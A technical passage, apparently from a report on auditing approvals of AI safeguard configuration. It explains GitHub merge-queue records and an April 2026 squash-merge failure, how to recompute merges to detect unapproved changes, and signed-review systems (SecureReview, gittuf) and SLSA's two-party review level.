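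Nobody else can verify what GitHub reports, though, because Ben doesn't sign his approval with his own key, and GitHub's signature on a squashed commit doesn't cover the review. If the database wrongly contained an approval, an auditor could check it only against Ben's memory and the company's own messages. For this reason, researchers who study dishonest servers have designed systems in which reviewers sign their approvals.

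A GitHub employee is unlikely to forge an approval for a customer, but GitHub's own checks have had flaws. Before changes that GitHub announced in 2023, a user could create a merge commit locally, include unreviewed changes and push it to a protected branch, and GitHub would accept it if the parent commits were right. GitHub also added up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit and target branch, so a change could merge even if its own pull request had too few. The new check on merge contents applies only where a company dismisses stale approvals or requires approval of the last push. An investigator should compare the approved and merged contents herself for merges from before 2023, even if GitHub's rules allowed them, and for merges made through a merge queue, because GitHub builds those commits after the reviewers have finished.

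## GitHub's merge queue failure of April 2026

Two changes can each pass their tests alone and still break a product once both are in the main branch. A merge queue guards against this by testing each approved pull request together with those ahead of it and merging them in order. Block, a customer quoted by GitHub, said the queue had practically eliminated build failures after merges, which used to happen several times a week. For a few hours in April 2026, however, GitHub's queue put wrong content on customers' main branches, and their approval records did not show the error.

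### How a queue turns approved changes into new commits

Reviewers read a diff, but a commit is a snapshot of the whole repository, not a set of changes, as *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) stresses. If the main branch has changed since the author started work, GitHub has to build a new snapshot that combines those changes with the author's.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the safety team finds that too much gets through. Ana opens a pull request that lowers it to 0.60, and Carla from the safety team approves it. Meanwhile Dev, another engineer, opens a pull request that rewrites the greeting in the system prompt, and Ben approves it. Both branches start from the same version of main. Ana's pull request enters the queue first and Dev's second.

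GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the next steps. GitHub creates one temporary branch containing main plus Ana's change, and another containing main, Ana's change and Dev's. GitHub then has the company's test system run the required checks on both branches. If the checks pass, GitHub merges the second branch into main, which now has both changes. The commits on the temporary branches have different hashes from those in the pull requests, so neither Carla nor Ben has seen these commits.

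GitHub may also build these snapshots more than once. If Ana's checks fail, GitHub removes her pull request from the queue and rebuilds Dev's branch without her change. If a colleague's pull request jumps to the front of the queue, GitHub rebuilds both branches on top of it. So when Ben approves, nobody yet knows which snapshot will land.

The company also chooses whether all required checks must pass on the commit for each pull request or only on the last commit in the group. Under the looser setting, Ana's commit could land after failing a check, as long as the last commit, which combines her change with Dev's, passed it.

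### Records the queue leaves

The queue adds several records to the review object and the rule check. GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reference for programs that query its database, lists most of them. The group and its checks appear in GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads*, which covers the automatic messages GitHub sends to other software.

| Record | Contents | Which of the five facts it supports |
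|---|---|---|
| Queue entry | Who queued the pull request, when, and the entry's base and head commits | Same content, right order |
| "Added to merge queue" event | Who queued it and when | Right order |
| Merge group message | The combined commit that needs testing | Same content |
| Check results | Whether that commit passed | None directly, but they identify what the company tested |
| Merged event | The account, the time and the final commit | Same content, right order |
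| Last commit of the pull request | Its hash, even after someone deletes the branch | Same content, by comparison with the approved commit |

None of these proves that the author and the approver were different people or that the approver was allowed to approve. Ana can queue her own pull request, and queuing isn't approval. The investigator still needs the review and the rules in force to establish those two facts. The queue's records also end at the merge, so they don't show what ran in production.

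The time in the queue event needs careful interpretation because, according to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, Ana can click "Merge when ready" before Carla approves, and GitHub queues the pull request once it meets the requirements. A click before the approval therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Administrators can also merge directly if the settings allow it, so a merge with no queue event on a branch that requires the queue is a reason to look for a bypass.

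A queue entry describes a pull request that is waiting to merge, so it may no longer exist when an investigator looks for it months later. GitHub sends the merge group message to connected apps, and sends another when the group merges or becomes invalid. A company that wants to keep these messages should have the receiving app store them.

### What went wrong on 23 April

The failure affected squash merges. According to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), some merges may have gone wrong between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC. GitHub posted its first notice at 19:50, nearly four hours after the problem began. At 21:18 it was still rolling out the fix to GitHub Enterprise Cloud with Data Residency, a separate version of the service, so customers there also have to check merges made after 20:43.

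GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, later wrote that squash merges had undone changes from earlier pull requests and commits when a merge group contained more than one pull request. The notice during the incident had also named rebase merges, but Fedorov wrote that these were unaffected. He counted 658 affected repositories and 2,092 affected pull requests. The Stack (2026) confused the two figures and reported that teams on "2,092 projects" had to repair their work.

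In a root cause analysis quoted by The Stack, GitHub attributed the failure to new code that changed how the queue computed the merge base, the version from which Git works out what each side has changed. The code belonged to an unreleased feature that GitHub had meant to keep behind a switch, but the switch didn't cover every case. GitHub learned of the fault from customers. Its automated monitoring had missed it because the fault affected the correctness of merges, not the availability of the service.

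Trunk's *What Happens If a Merge Queue Builds on the Wrong Commit* describes a pull request that reviewers approved with 29 lines added and 34 removed. The merged commit added 245 lines and removed 1,137. GitHub showed no conflict, and the checks passed. Trunk sells a competing merge queue, so it has an interest in making the failure look bad, but its example fits GitHub's description.

Trunk also blames the design of GitHub's queue, which merges the branches it built for testing and uses different code from an ordinary merge. Trunk discards its test branches and then asks GitHub for an ordinary merge. This leaves fewer places for an error, but an ordinary merge can also create a snapshot that no reviewer has seen.

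The incident is poor evidence that merge queues in general are unreliable. One piece of faulty code affected one merge method for less than five hours, and other merges through the same queue were unaffected. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, gave an early count of 2,804 affected pull requests out of more than 4 million merged that day, about 0.07%. Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that an engineer at Modal, an affected company, called the use of such a large denominator dishonest. The engineer has a point, because the 4 million include merges that never went through a queue. For a team that used squash merges and large groups, the failure rate that afternoon could have been far higher.

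### How an approved safeguard could vanish

To merge two versions, Git goes back to their nearest common ancestor and uses it as the merge base, as *WizardMerge* (2024) explains. Where only one side differs from the base, Git takes that side. Where both sides differ from it in different ways, Git reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person. In Ana and Dev's case, the correct base is main as it stood before either change:

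| Version | Threshold | Greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Main before either change | 0.80 | Old |
| Main with Ana's change | 0.60 | Old |
| Dev's branch | 0.80 | New |
| Correct merge, with main before either change as the base | 0.60 | New |
| Wrong merge, with main after Ana's change as the base | 0.80 | New |

Dev never changed the threshold. His branch contains 0.80 only because he started it before Ana's change landed. With the correct base, Git finds that only Ana's side changed the threshold and keeps her 0.60. The wrong base already contains 0.60, so Git treats Dev's 0.80 as an edit. Ana's side matches that base, so there is no conflict, and Git takes 0.80.

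According to Trunk, the queue started from the point where a branch had left main instead of from the latest main. In this example, both versions of the error produce the files in Dev's branch. The merge would therefore silently undo everything else added to main since Dev started, which is how a small pull request could remove more than a thousand lines.

Afterwards, Ana's pull request is marked as merged, with Carla's approval. Ana's commit is still in the history with the right value, and GitHub was correct to say that no data was lost. Dev's pull request has Ben's approval. The merged files match those in Dev's branch, so comparing their tree hashes would not reveal the error. But Ben approved only a new greeting, and nobody approved raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80.

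The usual safeguards would probably have missed this. The setting that dismisses stale approvals would not have triggered, because Dev pushed nothing new, and GitHub's signature on a squashed commit shows only that GitHub created it. Tests may not have helped either, because if Ana had added one for the new threshold in the same pull request, the wrong merge would have removed both. Comparing production with main would have shown no difference, since the servers would load exactly what main contained.

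Someone searching the history for the person who weakened the safeguard would also find the wrong name, Dev's, because the threshold goes from 0.60 to 0.80 in his squashed commit.

### Recomputing the merge

An investigator can detect the error by redoing the merge. Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2018) point out in *le-git-imate* that Git's default merge always gives the same result from the same inputs, so anyone with those inputs can check what the server produced.

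For Dev's pull request, she needs the commit that Ben approved, which is in his review, and main as it stood just before the merge. A squashed commit has only one parent, and that parent is the earlier state of main. She then runs one command in a copy of the repository:

```
git merge-tree --write-tree <main before the merge> <approved commit>
```

According to Git's manual, this performs a merge without creating a commit or touching the working files, and prints the tree hash of the result. If that hash matches the tree hash of the commit that landed, GitHub merged exactly what Ben approved into main as it was at the time. Here the hashes differ because the recomputed threshold file contains 0.60 and the landed one contains 0.80. She has found the unapproved change without relying on the pull request page.

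She should let Git find the merge base. The command lets her specify one, but the manual warns that when the two branches have more than one possible base, this can lose changes from one side, which is the kind of error she is looking for.

A different hash can have causes other than a queue failure. If Dev pushed another commit after Ben's approval, she should repeat the calculation with the last commit of the pull request. If that result matches, GitHub merged the pull request correctly, but Ben had approved an older version. If neither matches, the merge itself needs explaining. A non-default merge strategy can also cause harmless mismatches, so she should look at the files that differ before drawing a conclusion.

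The test is less useful when the recomputed merge has a conflict. Git still prints a tree hash, but the files may contain conflict markers, so the hash can't show how a person would have resolved the conflict. The manual recommends checking the command's exit status, because a merge can have conflicts even when Git lists no conflicting files. GitHub removes a pull request from the queue if it conflicts with main, so a conflict in the recomputation suggests that someone resolved it in a later commit or that the pull request was merged outside the queue. Either way, a person chose the final content, and the investigator has to find out whether a reviewer saw it.

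Because of later commits, comparing the approved change with today's main would turn up many unrelated differences and could hide the error. If someone restored 0.60 the next morning, the current file would look right even though the service may have run overnight with 0.80. The investigator should therefore test each landed commit against its own parent.

She also has to test every merge in the period. Ana's commit passes, because GitHub merged it correctly before Dev's commit undid it. A pull request that lands after GitHub's fix can pass too, because it merges correctly into a main branch that already has the wrong threshold. Only Dev's commit fails, and an investigator who started from the missing safeguard might have no reason to look at a pull request about a greeting.

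Repairs can hide the evidence of a faulty merge. Fedorov wrote that GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically. Gergely reported that customers had to go through their history and restore missing code by hand, and that GitHub later emailed them lists of affected commits. Some teams may have force-pushed, which replaces the history of a branch. GitHub can record a force-push on a pull request, along with the commits before and after it. The investigator needs the earlier commit to find the faulty merge. A repair that moves the threshold back to 0.60 is also a safeguard change, so it should have its own approval.

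Afzali and colleagues considered recomputing merges too weak a defence against a dishonest server, which could, for example, merge the wrong commits and record them as the parents. For squash merges, the investigator also has to get the approved version from GitHub, whose work she is checking, unless the company saved its own copy.

Even a matching hash proves only that Git combined the approved changes according to its rules. *WizardMerge* includes an example of a merge that has no conflicts but produces incorrect code. The same could happen to a safeguard if Ana lowers the classifier's threshold in one file while Dev moves the classifier's settings to a new file, copying the old value of 0.80. Both changes are approved and the recomputed hash matches, but the classifier reads the new file and still uses 0.80.

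## Approvals signed and stored in the repository: SecureReview and gittuf

An investigator who recomputes a merge still depends on the forge for evidence of the approval. GitHub keeps Ben's review, and the rule that required it, in its own database, so the investigator has to trust those records. Two research systems, SecureReview and gittuf, store both the approval and the rule in the Git repository and sign them, so anyone with a copy can check the signatures.

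SecureReview comes from the group that designed le-git-imate. Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues point out in *Towards verifiable web-based code review systems* that even an auditor with access to the review database can't independently validate its contents. A compromised or dishonestly run server could hide an objection, count an approval from someone not entitled to give one, or apply a weaker rule than the company chose.

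### How SecureReview works

SecureReview is meant to guarantee that nobody can alter a stored review or the review policy without detection, and that no change counts as ready to merge unless its reviews, taken in order, satisfy the policy. It is also meant to let an auditor check both guarantees after the merge.

The system is a browser extension for GitHub and Gerrit that needs no server changes. The project owner first signs the review policy, which includes the public keys of everyone who may review. On GitHub, the owner's signature must also cover the file that names code owners and the file that controls what appears in a diff, because altering them could change who must review or what reviewers see.

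When Ben approves Ana's change, the extension puts his verdict, name and email address into a "review unit" and signs it with his private key. It then adds a commit to the pull request with the same files as before, Ben as the committer, and the review unit in the message. The commit would look roughly like this, without the signature that Ben's key adds to the commit as a whole:

```
tree       9c1e07...
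parent     d20c9f...
author     Ana <ana@example.com>
committer  Ben <ben@example.com>

Raise blocking threshold from 0.50 to 0.80

Review: Approve
Reviewer: Ben <ben@example.com>
Review signature: 5f83a1...
```

Ana could type a "Reviewed-by: Ben" line herself, but she can't produce Ben's signature. The tree hash in the signed commit ties his approval to the threshold of 0.80. Each review unit's signature also covers the previous unit's signature, so removing or changing a review in the middle breaks the chain.

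The person who merges the change checks the reviews and copies them into the merge commit's message, with or without their signatures. Without the signatures, the auditor has to trust that person completely. Even the signatures may not prove which content Ben approved if the change is squash merged, as Afzali and colleagues recommend on GitHub to keep the history short. In the published format, a review unit contains the verdict but no tree hash. The hash is in Ben's signed commit, which a squash merge leaves out of the main branch. Unless the company keeps the original commits, the auditor has to trust the merging person that Ben approved this content.

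To verify a branch, the auditor's software works through these steps:

1. Check the owner's signature on the policy.
2. Check the signature on every commit in the branch.
3. Collect the commits that belong to each pull request and extract their review units.
4. Check the signature on each review unit and its link to the previous one.
5. Replay the reviews in order against the policy. The software checks whether the author could propose the change, whether the reviewers could approve it, whether there were enough approvals, and whether any of them were out of date.

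If Ben approves 0.80 and Ana then changes the value to 0.95, the replay shows that the content changed after his approval. If the policy dismisses outdated approvals, his no longer counts. A change with no reviews fails unless the policy lets its author push directly.

Afzali and colleagues timed the extension on five GitHub and five Gerrit repositories. Signing and storing a review took 0.36 to 0.37 seconds on Gerrit and 0.61 to 0.69 seconds on GitHub, so their headline figure of under half a second holds only for Gerrit. These times exclude the final upload. Four signed reviews added about 2 KB to a merge commit. Verifying the latest 69 commits of a branch took a median of 0.91 seconds; 69 was the average number of commits between releases in the popular projects they examined.

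### What SecureReview leaves out

SecureReview's most important exclusion is careless reviewers. It doesn't try to detect someone who approves every change without reading it, and that person's signatures are still valid. It also enforces a policy even if the policy is badly designed.

SecureReview can't detect a server that discards the latest reviews in a chain. Suppose Ben approves at 10:05 and Carla from the safety team objects at 10:08. If the server discards Carla's review, the chain is still valid and ends with Ben's approval. Afzali and colleagues expect that honest reviewers would probably notice their missing reviews. That is plausible soon after the review, but it doesn't help an auditor who checks the chain a year later and doesn't know that Carla was involved.

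The system also assumes that the review policy never changes. Companies often tighten their rules after an incident, as xAI promised to do in May 2025, and a verifier with only the new policy would check old merges against the wrong rules. The designers describe how to add policy versions, but on GitHub this would require the server's help.

### What gittuf stores

gittuf handles changing policies and also protects the order of events. Its design appeared at a security conference in February 2025, where Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, described it as a way for every developer to check the forge's work. The name refers to The Update Framework, an earlier system for securing software updates. gittuf keeps a policy, a log and a set of approvals in a separate area of the repository. An ordinary clone omits this area, so an auditor has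 to fetch it as well.

The policy starts with a list of the repository owners' keys and the number of owners who must sign the policy. If it lists three owners and requires two signatures, any two of them can issue a new version. On GitHub, by contrast, a single administrator can change the review rule.

Each rule below this list covers a branch or folder and specifies which key holders may change it and how many of them must agree. The owners can delegate control of some rules. For example, they could let the head of the safety team decide who may edit the folder with the classifier thresholds, without letting her change the rules for anything else.

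gittuf's rules only add restrictions. According to its design document, if no rule covers a branch, any key may change it and verification succeeds. An auditor who sees a successful result must therefore also read the policy and confirm that it covered the file in question. If xAI's review rule didn't cover the route that Grok's prompt change took in May 2025, gittuf would not have flagged the gap.

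The log is called the reference state log. Whenever Ana pushes to a branch, her software adds an entry with the branch's name, the new commit's ID and the hash of the previous log entry, and signs it with her key. Each entry's hash depends on all the entries before it, so if someone removes or reorders entries, the log no longer matches the copies on other developers' computers.

If a developer force-pushes, for example to repair a faulty merge, the old entry stays in the log with the faulty commit's ID, and a new entry marks that entry as revoked.

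Approvals are attestations, that is, signed, machine-readable statements. Ben's approval of Ana's change has three fields:

```
TargetRef     refs/heads/main
FromTargetID  4b72d5...
ToTargetID    9c1e07...
```

`TargetRef` is the branch, `FromTargetID` is the commit it pointed to before the change, and `ToTargetID` is the tree hash of the complete repository after the change. Including `FromTargetID` prevents someone from reusing an old approval to move a branch backwards. If Ben once approved a threshold of 0.80 and the safety team has since lowered it to 0.60, his old approval can't authorise a return to 0.80.

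Yelgundhalli and colleagues chose a tree hash over a commit ID because Git can compute the merged files in advance. The commit ID depends on details, such as the commit's creation time, that are still unknown when Ben approves.

The attestation has no field for a verdict, because signing it counts as approval. The design document doesn't define a similar record for objections. If Carla requests changes, a SecureReview chain can include her review, but gittuf's log of approvals would not.

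### The verification rule

Suppose a log entry moves branch *b* from commit *c₀* to commit *c₁*, and someone signed the entry with key *k*. The verifier finds the latest policy that precedes the entry in the log, and takes from it the set *K* of keys trusted for *b* and the required number *t*. She then looks through the attestations that precede the entry. *A* is the set of keys in *K* that signed an attestation for branch *b*, starting revision *c₀* and the tree of *c₁*. The entry passes if both of these conditions hold:

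```
k ∈ K
1 + |A \ {k}| ≥ t
```

The 1 stands for the person who pushed. The second condition excludes *k* from *A*, so nobody can push a change and count as its approver with the same key.

Ana's company requires two of three keys for its main branch: Ana's, Ben's and Carla's. On the morning of the change, the log grows by two entries:

| Entry | Signed with | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Ben's key | Attestation for main, from `4b72d5` to tree `9c1e07` |
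| 42 | Ana's key | Main now points to `d20c9f` |

Before entry 42, main pointed to `4b72d5`, and commit `d20c9f` has the tree `9c1e07`. Ana's key is in *K* and Ben's is in *A*. The count is 1 + 1 = 2, so the entry passes.

Now suppose that after Ben signs, Ana raises the threshold to 0.95 and pushes that version. Entry 42 then points to a commit with a different tree, say `e57f13`. Ben's attestation is for `9c1e07`, so *A* is empty. The count is 1 + 0 = 1, and the entry fails.

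The rule also catches most other flaws in an approval. If Ana signs the attestation with her own key, the count doesn't increase. If an approver works on billing and the owners never added his key, that key isn't in *K*. If Ben signs after Ana pushes, his attestation comes too late in the log. A single calculation therefore checks whether the approver was entitled to approve, whether the content was the same, and whether the approval came before the push. It also requires two different keys, though one person could hold both. It doesn't check what the production servers loaded.

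If the forge doesn't use gittuf, the 0.95 threshold still reaches the main branch even though it fails the test, and the company finds out when someone runs the verification. A developer can then restore the last valid files in a new commit and mark the bad entry and any later entries for that branch as revoked. The servers may have been running with 0.95 in the meantime, unless the company's deployment system verifies the log before loading anything.

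According to the gittuf design document, last modified in May 2025, the software doesn't exactly follow the workflow described there. For example, it doesn't automatically verify new entries that it fetches, and when a change fails verification, it checks whether someone has already repaired the problem. Verification may therefore succeed even if the branch contained an unapproved change for a time, so an auditor should also read the revoked entries.

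### Judging a change by the rule of its day

gittuf records every version of the policy in the same log as the changes, which makes it possible to judge an old change by the rule that applied to it. Suppose the main branch required one signature until June, when the owners raised the number to two. If Ana merged a change alone in March, it passes, because the last policy before it required only her signature. The same merge in July fails. On GitHub, the auditor would need log entries that expire after 180 days unless the company exported them.

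This also exposes a rule that someone relaxed for only a few minutes. If the owners lower the requirement to one signature, merge a change and then restore the requirement, the log shows the lowered policy before the merge and the restored one after it, each with the signatures of the owners who approved it. gittuf doesn't treat this as a violation, since enough owners signed, but the auditor can see what happened and ask why.

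Old approvals remain valid when people leave. If the owners remove Ben's key in June, his approval from March still passes, because the verifier checks it against the policy from March. Yelgundhalli and colleagues contrast this with existing key management tools, which flag a person's earlier signatures as untrusted once the key is revoked or replaced.

But the first policy in the chain has no earlier policy to check it against, so the auditor has to get the first owners' keys from a source other than the repository or accept whichever keys he finds there. gittuf also treats everything before its introduction as valid, so a company that installs it today can't use it to prove that someone approved last year's changes.

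### Cost and adoption

To measure the overhead, Yelgundhalli and colleagues added rules and log entries to two busy repositories, those of Git itself and of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Storage grew by 0.70% to 3.62%. Verification took at most 0.59 seconds per push, on Kubernetes with 30 extra rules covering nearly 12,000 files. With a rule for the main branch only, verification on Kubernetes took 0.022 to 0.095 seconds per push.

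An auditor would care more about the total verification time, which for 1,000 pushes to Kubernetes was 22 seconds with the branch rule and almost seven minutes with the file rules. A company's prompts and thresholds would usually be far smaller than Kubernetes, so gittuf is unlikely to be too slow for them.

Adoption is at an earlier stage. *Introducing gittuf* (Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024) announced in January 2024 that the project, then in alpha, had joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation. *From Sandbox to Incubating* (OpenSSF, 2025) reported that gittuf had reached beta and moved up to the foundation's second stage for projects. By June 2026, Debian was packaging version 0.14.1, still short of a 1.0 release (Debian, 2026).

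Several open-source projects use gittuf, including gittuf itself. Bloomberg, which started with a pilot, is the only company that gittuf's designers name as a user. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where one of the designers works, Bloomberg's team was extending the tools to larger and more varied groups of engineers.

That designer, Reza Curtmola, told the university that adopting gittuf is "mostly an administrative or political decision". Full protection also requires every developer who contributes to a repository to use gittuf, because pushes made with ordinary Git add no entries to the log. Curtmola said the researchers still needed to understand what happens when some developers use gittuf and others don't.

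### Ben's key or the platform's key

So far, Ben has signed his approval himself, which requires a private key and software that can use it. But most reviewers just click a button on the forge's website. GitHub doesn't have Ben's private key, so it can't produce his signature when he clicks.

gittuf's GitHub App is a way around this. According to gittuf's guide to the app, it watches for activity on pull requests, and when someone approves one, it writes an approval attestation into the repository. It also adds a check to the pull request that indicates whether the approvals satisfy the policy. The app has its own key, which the owners add to the policy, and gittuf's source code describes that key as the one for verifying signatures on GitHub approvals.

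The app's signature therefore proves that the app recorded an approval from Ben, which it learned about from GitHub. It doesn't prove that Ben approved. The difference matters when someone asks who could have produced a false record:

| Record of Ben's approval | Key that signs it | Who could create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's review object | None | GitHub, or someone using Ben's account |
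| Attestation from the app | The app's | GitHub, whoever runs the app, or someone using Ben's account |
| Attestation from Ben | Ben's | Someone with Ben's key |

On this measure, the app is slightly worse than GitHub's own record, because it adds another party that the auditor has to trust. But the attestation becomes part of the log, so GitHub could not quietly change or delete it later, and the auditor can read it without access to GitHub. gittuf also has a command for recording that someone dismissed an approval.

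AI companies normally have to run the app themselves, because OpenSSF's hosted version is for public repositories and internal prompts and thresholds are usually in private ones. The company then controls the key that signs its employees' approvals. GitHub has no stake in the outcome, so an auditor who relied on the app alone would lose the advantage of a disinterested record. The auditor should compare the app's attestations with the reviews on GitHub.

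An attack on Top.gg, a directory of bots for the chat service Discord, shows the value of personal keys. Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe how attackers took over a contributor's GitHub account, probably with stolen browser cookies, and added a malicious commit through the website. They don't appear to have obtained the contributor's signing keys. If a policy had required personal signatures, control of the account would not have been enough. With the app, however, an approval clicked from a stolen account would still produce a correctly signed attestation.

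Microsoft has added a simpler way for reviewers to sign with their own keys. On 15 June 2026, alexr00 (2026) proposed an option for its GitHub Pull Requests extension in *Add support for attestation commit*, and merged it three days later. The option lets a user vouch for a pull request by pushing an empty signed commit to it, even if the other commits are unsigned. According to GitHub Copilot's summary of the proposal, a reviewer can also ask for such a commit when submitting a review.

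An empty commit has the same tree hash as the commit before it, so Ben's signature would cover exactly the content he reviewed. The extension brings one part of SecureReview's design to an ordinary programming tool, but without the signed policy, the chain of reviews or a standard procedure for verifying them. The author of a pull request can also add an attestation commit, so an auditor has to check who signed it before counting it as an approval.

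Squash merging would also drop Ben's empty commit from the main branch. Some companies configure GitHub to ignore approvals from people who have pushed to the pull request. They would need to test whether GitHub treats a reviewer's empty commit as a contribution, because if it does, signing an approval might disqualify it.

### Exact approvals and merge queues

gittuf's precision causes trouble when several changes are waiting to merge. In the earlier example of a merge queue, Ana lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 with Carla's approval, and Dev rewrites the greeting in the system prompt with Ben's approval. Suppose Carla and Ben both sign gittuf attestations before either change merges:

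| | Starting revision | Resulting content |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's approval of Ana's change | Main before either change | 0.60, old greeting |
| Ben's approval of Dev's change | Main before either change | 0.80, new greeting |
| Ana's merge | Main before either change | 0.60, old greeting |
| Dev's merge | Main with Ana's change | 0.60, new greeting |

Carla's attestation matches Ana's merge. Ben's attestation doesn't match Dev's merge in either column. Dev hasn't changed his work since Ben approved it, but gittuf's rule still requires Ben to approve again.

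If ten changes are approved against the same version of the main branch, only the first to merge can use its original approval. If reviewers signed every waiting change again after each merge, they would sign 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 approvals in total. They could wait until the order is settled and sign only once, but then a person has to act between the tests and each merge, which a queue is supposed to avoid. The queue also has no key in the policy, so someone else has to sign the log entry for each merge. SecureReview has a related problem, and Afzali and colleagues list automatic merges by the server as a question for future work.

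The same strictness would have helped during GitHub's failure in April 2026. In the example, Dev's faulty merge had the tree hash that Ben approved, but gittuf would still have rejected it because the starting revision was wrong. However, gittuf would reject the correct merge for the same reason, so the company couldn't tell from the rejection alone that a safeguard had disappeared.

An auditor can tell the two cases apart by recomputing the merge, this time using the starting revision in Ben's attestation as the merge base and the tree he approved as Dev's side. If the result matches, the auditor can reasonably accept Ben's approval, but this is a weaker standard than gittuf's because Ben never approved the combined files.

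A company could also give a key to the merge queue or another program and let it sign an approval whenever the recomputed merge matches. Reviewers would then have less to do, but the final signature would again come from a platform.

For AI configuration, the simplest solution may be to avoid the queue. A company that keeps its prompts and thresholds in a separate repository, with a few changes a day, can ask reviewers to sign again when two changes collide. That would be impractical in a large code base with hundreds of merges a day. Even pushes to different branches compete there because all branches share one log, so if a colleague adds an entry first, Ana's software has to fetch it and try again.

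### Time, keys and the company itself

The log shows that Ben's approval came before Ana's push, but not when either happened, because its dates are no more reliable than those in other Git commits. If the servers loaded the new threshold at 10:40 and Ben and Ana added their entries that evening, the log would show the same order as if they had followed the rules. The auditor still needs an independent timestamp, such as the one GitHub adds to a review, and a record of what the servers loaded.

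A server could also keep presenting an old version of the log. The gittuf design document acknowledges this risk, and gittuf relies on developers to notice the problem when they talk to each other. An outside auditor, who isn't part of those conversations, should ask several developers for the ID of the newest entry and compare their answers.

The rule counts keys, but the auditor wants to know how many people approved the change. If Ana has access to Ben's key, she can produce both signatures and the change passes. Mockus's study of public commits suggests that people share keys. Newer versions of gittuf let the policy list people as well as keys, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gittuf*. Someone at the company still has to decide which keys belong to which person, and the auditor has to check that decision.

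Stolen keys are harder to deal with afterwards. Removing Ben's key from the policy stops a thief from approving anything new, but earlier signatures remain valid. The company has to work out which signatures Ben made himself and revoke the log entries for the others. To do that, it needs to know when the theft happened, but the log has no reliable dates.

gittuf's designers wanted to protect developers from a compromised forge or a few dishonest colleagues. An outside auditor also has to consider whether the company itself is deceiving him. If it controls all the developers' keys, for example because it issues them and keeps copies, it could write a new log from the beginning, with an approval for every change, and every signature in it would be valid. The auditor can limit this risk by saving the hash of the newest log entry at each visit. Any later copy of the log must contain that entry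 with the same history before it, so the company can't rewrite anything that happened before his last visit without being found out.

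## The SLSA standard's requirement for two-party review

With gittuf, each company decides in its own policy whether to require a second signature. An outside auditor could compare companies more easily if they all claimed to meet the same published requirement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard for protecting software against tampering, includes a requirement for two-party review.

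The standard consists of tracks, each of which covers one part of software production and is divided into levels. The Source track, which covers how changes get into a repository, is new in version 1.2. SLSA (2025) announced the approved version on 24 November 2025, after a two-week public review that led to no changes. Version 1.2 was still current in June 2026, according to the SLSA website.

SLSA's *Source* chapter defines a track with four levels. At Level 1, an organisation keeps its files in a version control system such as Git. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, along with tamper-resistant evidence of how each new version was made. At Level 3, the platform that hosts the repository continuously enforces rules for protected branches. The organisation chooses these rules, so it could reach Level 3 without requiring review. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to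 every change.

A level applies to one version of a repository. If a company says it is "at Level 4", an auditor has to ask which branch and commits it means.

### What Level 4 requires

Two or more trusted persons must agree to a change before it merges into the protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Ana and Ben meet the requirement because he approves her change before it merges. Approval after the merge would be too late, even if the servers had not yet loaded the new threshold.

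Review must cover the final revision, so if Ana raises the value from 0.80 to 0.95 at 10:12, someone has to review 0.95 too. SLSA's first version, from 2021, left this optional. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* described someone changing a pull request after a colleague had approved it, but concluded that "the productivity hit is considered too great" to require another review.

An approval holds only for its context, such as one branch of one repository. If Ben approves a threshold of 0.80 for a branch that only internal testers use, the company needs a new approval to move that value to the main branch. The rule suits AI configuration because a threshold that is harmless in a test may not be safe for the public. It still allows well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

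The forge must also clearly show reviewers the result of accepting the change. In the example of GitHub's merge queue failure, Ben saw only a new greeting, but the merge also undid Ana's threshold. On a strict reading, GitHub did not meet this requirement for that merge, although Ben did nothing wrong.

Level 4 is less demanding about who the two people are. The organisation must authorise a trusted person to propose and approve changes, but that person doesn't need to know anything about classifiers, so Ben could work on billing and still count. A company can add a stricter rule. SLSA's examples include expert review, in which each part of the source has identified experts who approve changes to it in advance.

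The standard requires two people, but a forge compares accounts. The 2021 version of SLSA's *Requirements* required both people to log in by a method that "maps back to a specific person". SLSA 1.2 requires the forge to document how it identifies people, but only recommends that it attribute activity to authenticated identities. If Ana approved her own change from a second account, she would violate Level 4, but the evidence might not show it.

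### Provenance and the verification summary

SLSA uses two kinds of attestations as evidence. Source provenance describes how a particular version came to exist. The forge has to create it when it updates the branch, so a company can't reconstruct it after an incident. Each platform chooses the format and must document it. One platform might include a code review record with Ben's name, and another might list only the account that pushed and the rules in force.

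The verification summary gives only the conclusion. For Ana's change it would look roughly like this, with the fields simplified:

```
verifier         the forge's verification service
subject          commit d20c9f...
branch           refs/heads/main
time verified    10:21
policy           main branch rules, version 7
result           PASSED
verified levels  SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4
```

The summary has no field for the author, the reviewer or the approval time. According to the full SLSA specification, summaries let recipients rely on a conclusion without seeing all the evidence, and let producers keep details of their process confidential. A company in xAI's position could publish a summary for every prompt change without naming an employee.

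| What must be shown | Verification summary | Source provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | The platform's claim, without names | Names, if the platform records reviews |
| Entitled reviewer | A claim that both were trusted persons | The rules in force, and perhaps the reviewer |
| Same content | The merged commit, and a claim that the review covered it | The merged commit; the approved version only if the platform includes it |
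| Right order in time | A claim that approval came before the merge | The time of the merge, and perhaps of the approval |
| Same content in production | Nothing | Nothing |

To verify a summary, an auditor checks its signature and decides the highest SLSA level for which he trusts the platform that issued it. He then compares the commit, repository, branch and level with what he expected. Reading the provenance is optional under SLSA, but an auditor who wants to know whether Ben approved the threshold has to do it.

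Under SLSA, anyone allowed to access a version of the source must also be able to get the evidence in its summary and provenance. On GitHub, however, read access to a repository isn't enough to see the results of its rule checks.

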